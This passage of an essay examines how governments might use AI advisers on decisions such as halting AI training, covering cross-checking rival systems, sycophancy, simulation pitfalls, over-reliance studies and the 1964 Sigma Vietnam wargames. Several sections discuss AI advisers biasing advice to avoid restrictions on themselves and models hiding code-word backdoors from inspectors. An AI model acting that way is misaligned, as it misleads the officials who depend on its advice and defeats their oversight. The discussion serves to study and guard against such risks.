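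He also hopes that AI can help with the remaining questions about values. An adviser might notice that a minister would accept three years of delay to remove a point of AI risk, but only three months to remove a point of equally serious pandemic risk. The minister would then have a reason to reconsider, though consistency doesn't determine which figure to change.

Wiblin objected that the source of training feedback is harder to see in philosophy. Anyone can check in July whether a rival joined the halt in June, but no event will ever show that k should have been 3. Shulman again proposed relying on rules of reasoning that have passed tests on known answers. That would give ministers reason to trust an adviser's logic, but much less reason to trust its aims, because an adviser can reason flawlessly from any value of k. Ministers could instead test advice about aims by asking whether people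 still agree with it after long reflection, but a very persuasive system might pass that test with bad advice.

Shulman also warns that, although few people would buy a service that promised to lie to them, some might buy one that promised to protect their faith or politics from doubt. Cheap AI labour could also produce polished propaganda for views that few experts would defend. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding overall.

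### Advisers with a stake in the answer

AI companies lose money if a government stops them from training new models, so their systems' advice about such a halt comes from an interested party. A system may also have acquired its own aims in training, such as avoiding restrictions on itself.

A small bias could change the decision. If the halt cuts the risk by one point but the adviser reports only 0.6 points, the break-even value of k rises from 2 to 3.3. A minister whose exchange rate is 3 would then oppose the halt without noticing anything odd in the advice.

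Shulman's remedy is for rival parties to build and inspect their own systems, then compare answers. Each would train a model to predict events accurately, or adapt an existing one. Its computer scientists would then use interpretability techniques to examine the model's internal workings and find what it represents as true. He compares this to scientists of different religions, who agree on when dinosaurs lived although their creation stories conflict. People who can't check the science themselves can still take that agreement seriously.

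Comparing systems from different builders helps only if the builders have opposed interests in the question. Systems built by the political left and right could be used to check each other on taxes, because each side would gain from a different error. Two AI companies, however, might be fierce competitors and still both gain from advice against the halt. If the halt has a 50% chance of holding and both companies' systems put it at 35%, comparing them won't reveal the error. Including a system from a group that would benefit from a halt would make the comparison more informative, but few such groups could afford to build a leading model.

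The errors must also be independent, but language models share many of theirs. The inspection has to work as well. A model can behave normally until it receives a secret code word, and Shulman thinks this would currently be very hard to rule out. Testers can't try every possible code word. If it had ten letters, a team testing a million strings a day would need nearly 400,000 years to try them all.

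Shulman acknowledges that the hardest case is when one country or company is far ahead. The others can't build a comparable system, and the leader may refuse to share its own because that would give away its bargaining power. He suggests that a weaker model could cross-examine a stronger one, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. This would work well for a loophole in a treaty, which the weaker model can confirm once the stronger one points it out, but less well for a prediction that a rival will break the treaty next year.

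Most voters couldn't check a model even if they had all its code. Shulman therefore wants each faction to have people it trusts among those who build or audit the systems. For the halt, that would mean including auditors chosen by its supporters as well as by the industry.

### Goldhaber's obstacles

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that shared advice could help humanity coordinate. He imagines everyone having a trusted AI adviser, with the advisers using reliable, shared methods for finding the truth. If AI that rapidly builds better AI really were dangerous, the advisers would warn people, and everyone would know that others were getting the same warning, which would make it easier to agree to stop. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build an adviser to reach a conclusion chosen in advance, because that would destroy the trust the plan depends on.

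He lists six obstacles:

- **Sycophancy:** advisers might tell people what they already believe, only more convincingly.
- **Validation:** people might not be able to confirm that good advice is good.
- **Bias:** companies have an incentive to play down catastrophic risks, and this could influence their systems' advice.
- **Truth-washing:** many groups will claim that their AI is truthful, and people may struggle to tell which claims are honest.
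- **Disempowerment:** reliance on advisers could be the first step towards people losing control of decisions.
- **Speed:** building a trustworthy adviser may take much longer than building a merely clever one.

Goldhaber isn't sure that people can overcome these obstacles, and differences in aims could be another. Two ministers who get the same accurate advice will still disagree about the halt if one has an exchange rate of 1 and the other has a rate of 3. Goldhaber's plan works best for dangers so large that nearly everyone would want to avoid them, whatever their exchange rate.

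### When simulated futures look too real

An honest AI adviser can still mislead people by how it presents its results. In a nuclear crisis, generative AI could turn a few ambiguous signals into an animation of a missile attack labelled "80% likely within four days". The vivid detail and the percentage make the scenario look like a forecast, and leaders with minutes to decide may treat it as one.

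Repetition can make extreme outcomes seem normal. Suppose a system simulates a crisis 1,000 times a night and shows staff only the 20 runs that end in nuclear war. After 30 nights, they have watched 600 simulated nuclear wars and none of the 29,400 runs that ended differently. They might start planning as if nuclear war were the usual result.

A system may also confidently label behaviour that is deliberately ambiguous. In 2025 Iran responded to American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar, but planned the attack to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but a system that sorted events into "hostile" and "peaceful" might have recorded only an attack. If its users then raised their alert level, the other side's system could classify that as preparation for war, and each side would seem to confirm the other's fears.

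Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful. They argue that AI's detachment could help leaders understand an opponent and find opportunities for restraint. The evidence on both sides comes mainly from history, psychology and invented scenarios, because nobody can run an experiment on a real nuclear crisis. Researchers can more easily measure how people respond to AI advice in simpler decisions.

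### Experiments on relying too much on AI

In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its answers. Half could consult ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations, while the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, accuracy on those was more than 20 percentage points lower in the second group. The trial was small, but it suggests that training doesn't fully protect experts from bad advice.

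In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. A ministry that gives its officials one short course on AI might therefore make over-reliance worse.

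People can also lose out by rejecting AI advice. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions. Those with an AI assistant were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that offered no forecasts. The improvement appeared even when the researchers told the assistant to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Checking AI advice also takes time. In a 2024 exercise about a Taiwan crisis, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Officials might not have that time under a law that requires training to stop by midnight.

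### The Vietnam wargame of September 1964

Leaders can also disregard a simulation whose warning turns out to be right. The Pentagon ran the Sigma wargames about Vietnam between 1962 and 1967. In 1964 the main question was whether bombing North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

Mid-ranking officers and officials played Sigma I-64 in April. Sigma II-64, in September, involved much more senior people. According to *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009), they included National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy, CIA director John McCone, Air Force chief Curtis LeMay and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

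In the September game, the American team's aircraft destroyed every target on their original list in the North, but the North sent more troops south instead of giving in. The game ended with the United States still bombing and the situation in South Vietnam worse than ever, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985). Schneider and Ganz found in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (2024) that the whole series of games repeatedly pointed to a costly quagmire, even though the players, rules and scenarios changed. The United States began sustained bombing early in 1965 and soon sent ground troops, but Saigon fell ten years later.

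Some often-repeated details about the game are doubtful. The historian and general H. R. McMaster wrote that "the game" ended after five years of fighting, with 500,000 American troops committed. That doesn't match Sigma II-64, which seems to have covered only the spring of an imagined 1965. LeMay did furiously claim that a game was rigged, but Ford, a CIA officer who attended the April game, places the outburst there in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. The Los Angeles Times has Wheeler leading the North Vietnamese team, while other accounts put him on the American side.

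The timing helps explain why the September game changed so little. Ford reports that a White House meeting on 7 September, the day before the game began, reached a consensus that air attacks were "inevitable", probably starting early in the new year.

The results may not have reached President Johnson either. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they got past Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, but Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a related study, believed the president had probably read the findings. The games reduced McCone's confidence in bombing, and Under Secretary of State George Ball cited one of them when he argued against it. But LeMay, Bundy and McNamara dismissed them. Critics complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they overemphasised emotion at the expense of rational calculations of damage. Hoover Institution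 coverage of a later event on the games notes that Bundy and McNamara were also in the small group that regularly had lunch with the president.

Robert Johnson's group, which gave the warning, also couldn't suggest another strategy that would prevent a Communist victory, and policymakers refused to accept a negotiated settlement that they expected to lead to one.

The leaders' aims also mattered. Ford says they cared mainly about America's position in the world, not about Vietnam for its own sake. An official who thought the United States had to be seen to fight might have supported bombing even without expecting it to work. Some of what looks like a refusal to accept the evidence may therefore have been a disagreement about aims, which the game couldn't settle.

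The officials had some reason to doubt the forecast, because referees decided what the bombing achieved and ruled out the use of nuclear weapons. As with the games at Newport, nobody could tell in advance which results would resemble later events. *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* accepts that policymakers were right to be sceptical of a game's predictions, but calls their failure to re-examine their assumptions a "colossal missed opportunity". Players could have checked one of those assumptions without trusting the game. Robert Johnson's group had already concluded that North Vietnam cared more about controlling the South than about saving its factories, so threatening to bomb them was unlikely to make it give up.

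### Practices for using the results

Before running a simulation, analysts should write down their main assumptions, including any rate at which it trades one aim for another. At the same time, officials should say what result would make them change the plan. If LeMay had agreed in advance on how much damage each raid would do, he would have found it harder to call the game rigged afterwards. If no result would change an official's mind, the other participants should know that before they spend months on the exercise. The simulation should take place before the main decision and include at least one serious alternative to the plan.

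A ministry should publish its failures as well as its successes. If it runs 40 exercises and publishes only the four that resembled later events, outsiders will think its simulations are much more accurate than they are. Some results are too sensitive to publish because they would show a rival where the halt is weak, but the ministry can still give the complete record to a parliamentary committee or independent auditors.

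When models give different answers, decision-makers should see each one. Suppose three models put the chance that the halt holds at 20%, 30% and 70%. The average of 40% hides that one estimate is far higher than the others. The high estimate might come from assuming that inspectors can enter every data centre, and officials can check that assumption.

Officials should record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They may still change it too readily, but the record will show how often they did so and whether the change helped. The ministers who make the decision should give their reasons in their own words, so that parliament can question them. This partly conflicts with one benefit Shulman sees in AI advice, that leaders can point to it if things go wrong. That protection might give a cautious official the courage to follow good advice. It might also let a minister order a disastrous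 halt, or refuse a necessary one, and blame the software. A minister can cite the advice as evidence, but should still explain why it was good enough to act on and which exchange rate the decision used.

### Who can afford the best simulation

Rich governments and large AI companies will gain most if the best simulations are expensive. Suppose a law halting work on a new technology has a loophole that turns up, on average, once in 10,000 simulated attempts to evade the law. A ministry that can afford 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a company that can afford 10,000 has about a 63% chance. The company could then keep the loophole secret and use it once the law was in force.

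A rich actor's advantage is largest where simulators already work well, such as in searching a law or treaty for weaknesses. It is smaller for questions that extra runs can't answer, such as whether a rival's leader will join a halt in development. But such an actor can also pay for better data and more skilled analysts, and can present its results more persuasively.

Goldhaber's plan depends on almost everyone having access to similarly good advice. If only a few governments have it, the others may reasonably suspect that any agreement those governments propose is a trap. A small country negotiating over the halt would have to choose between trusting a richer country's simulation and refusing a deal that might benefit it.

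Public funding could narrow the gap, for example by paying for a simulator that smaller countries, opposition parties and independent researchers could share. Whoever ran it would choose its starting assumptions, so users would need to be able to change them. Shulman says that small research groups can't match AI companies' resources, but that their independence from the companies is an enormous advantage. They can test the companies' systems for dishonesty and bias and publish what they find. A government that can't afford a leading model of its own could use those results to decide which advice to trust.
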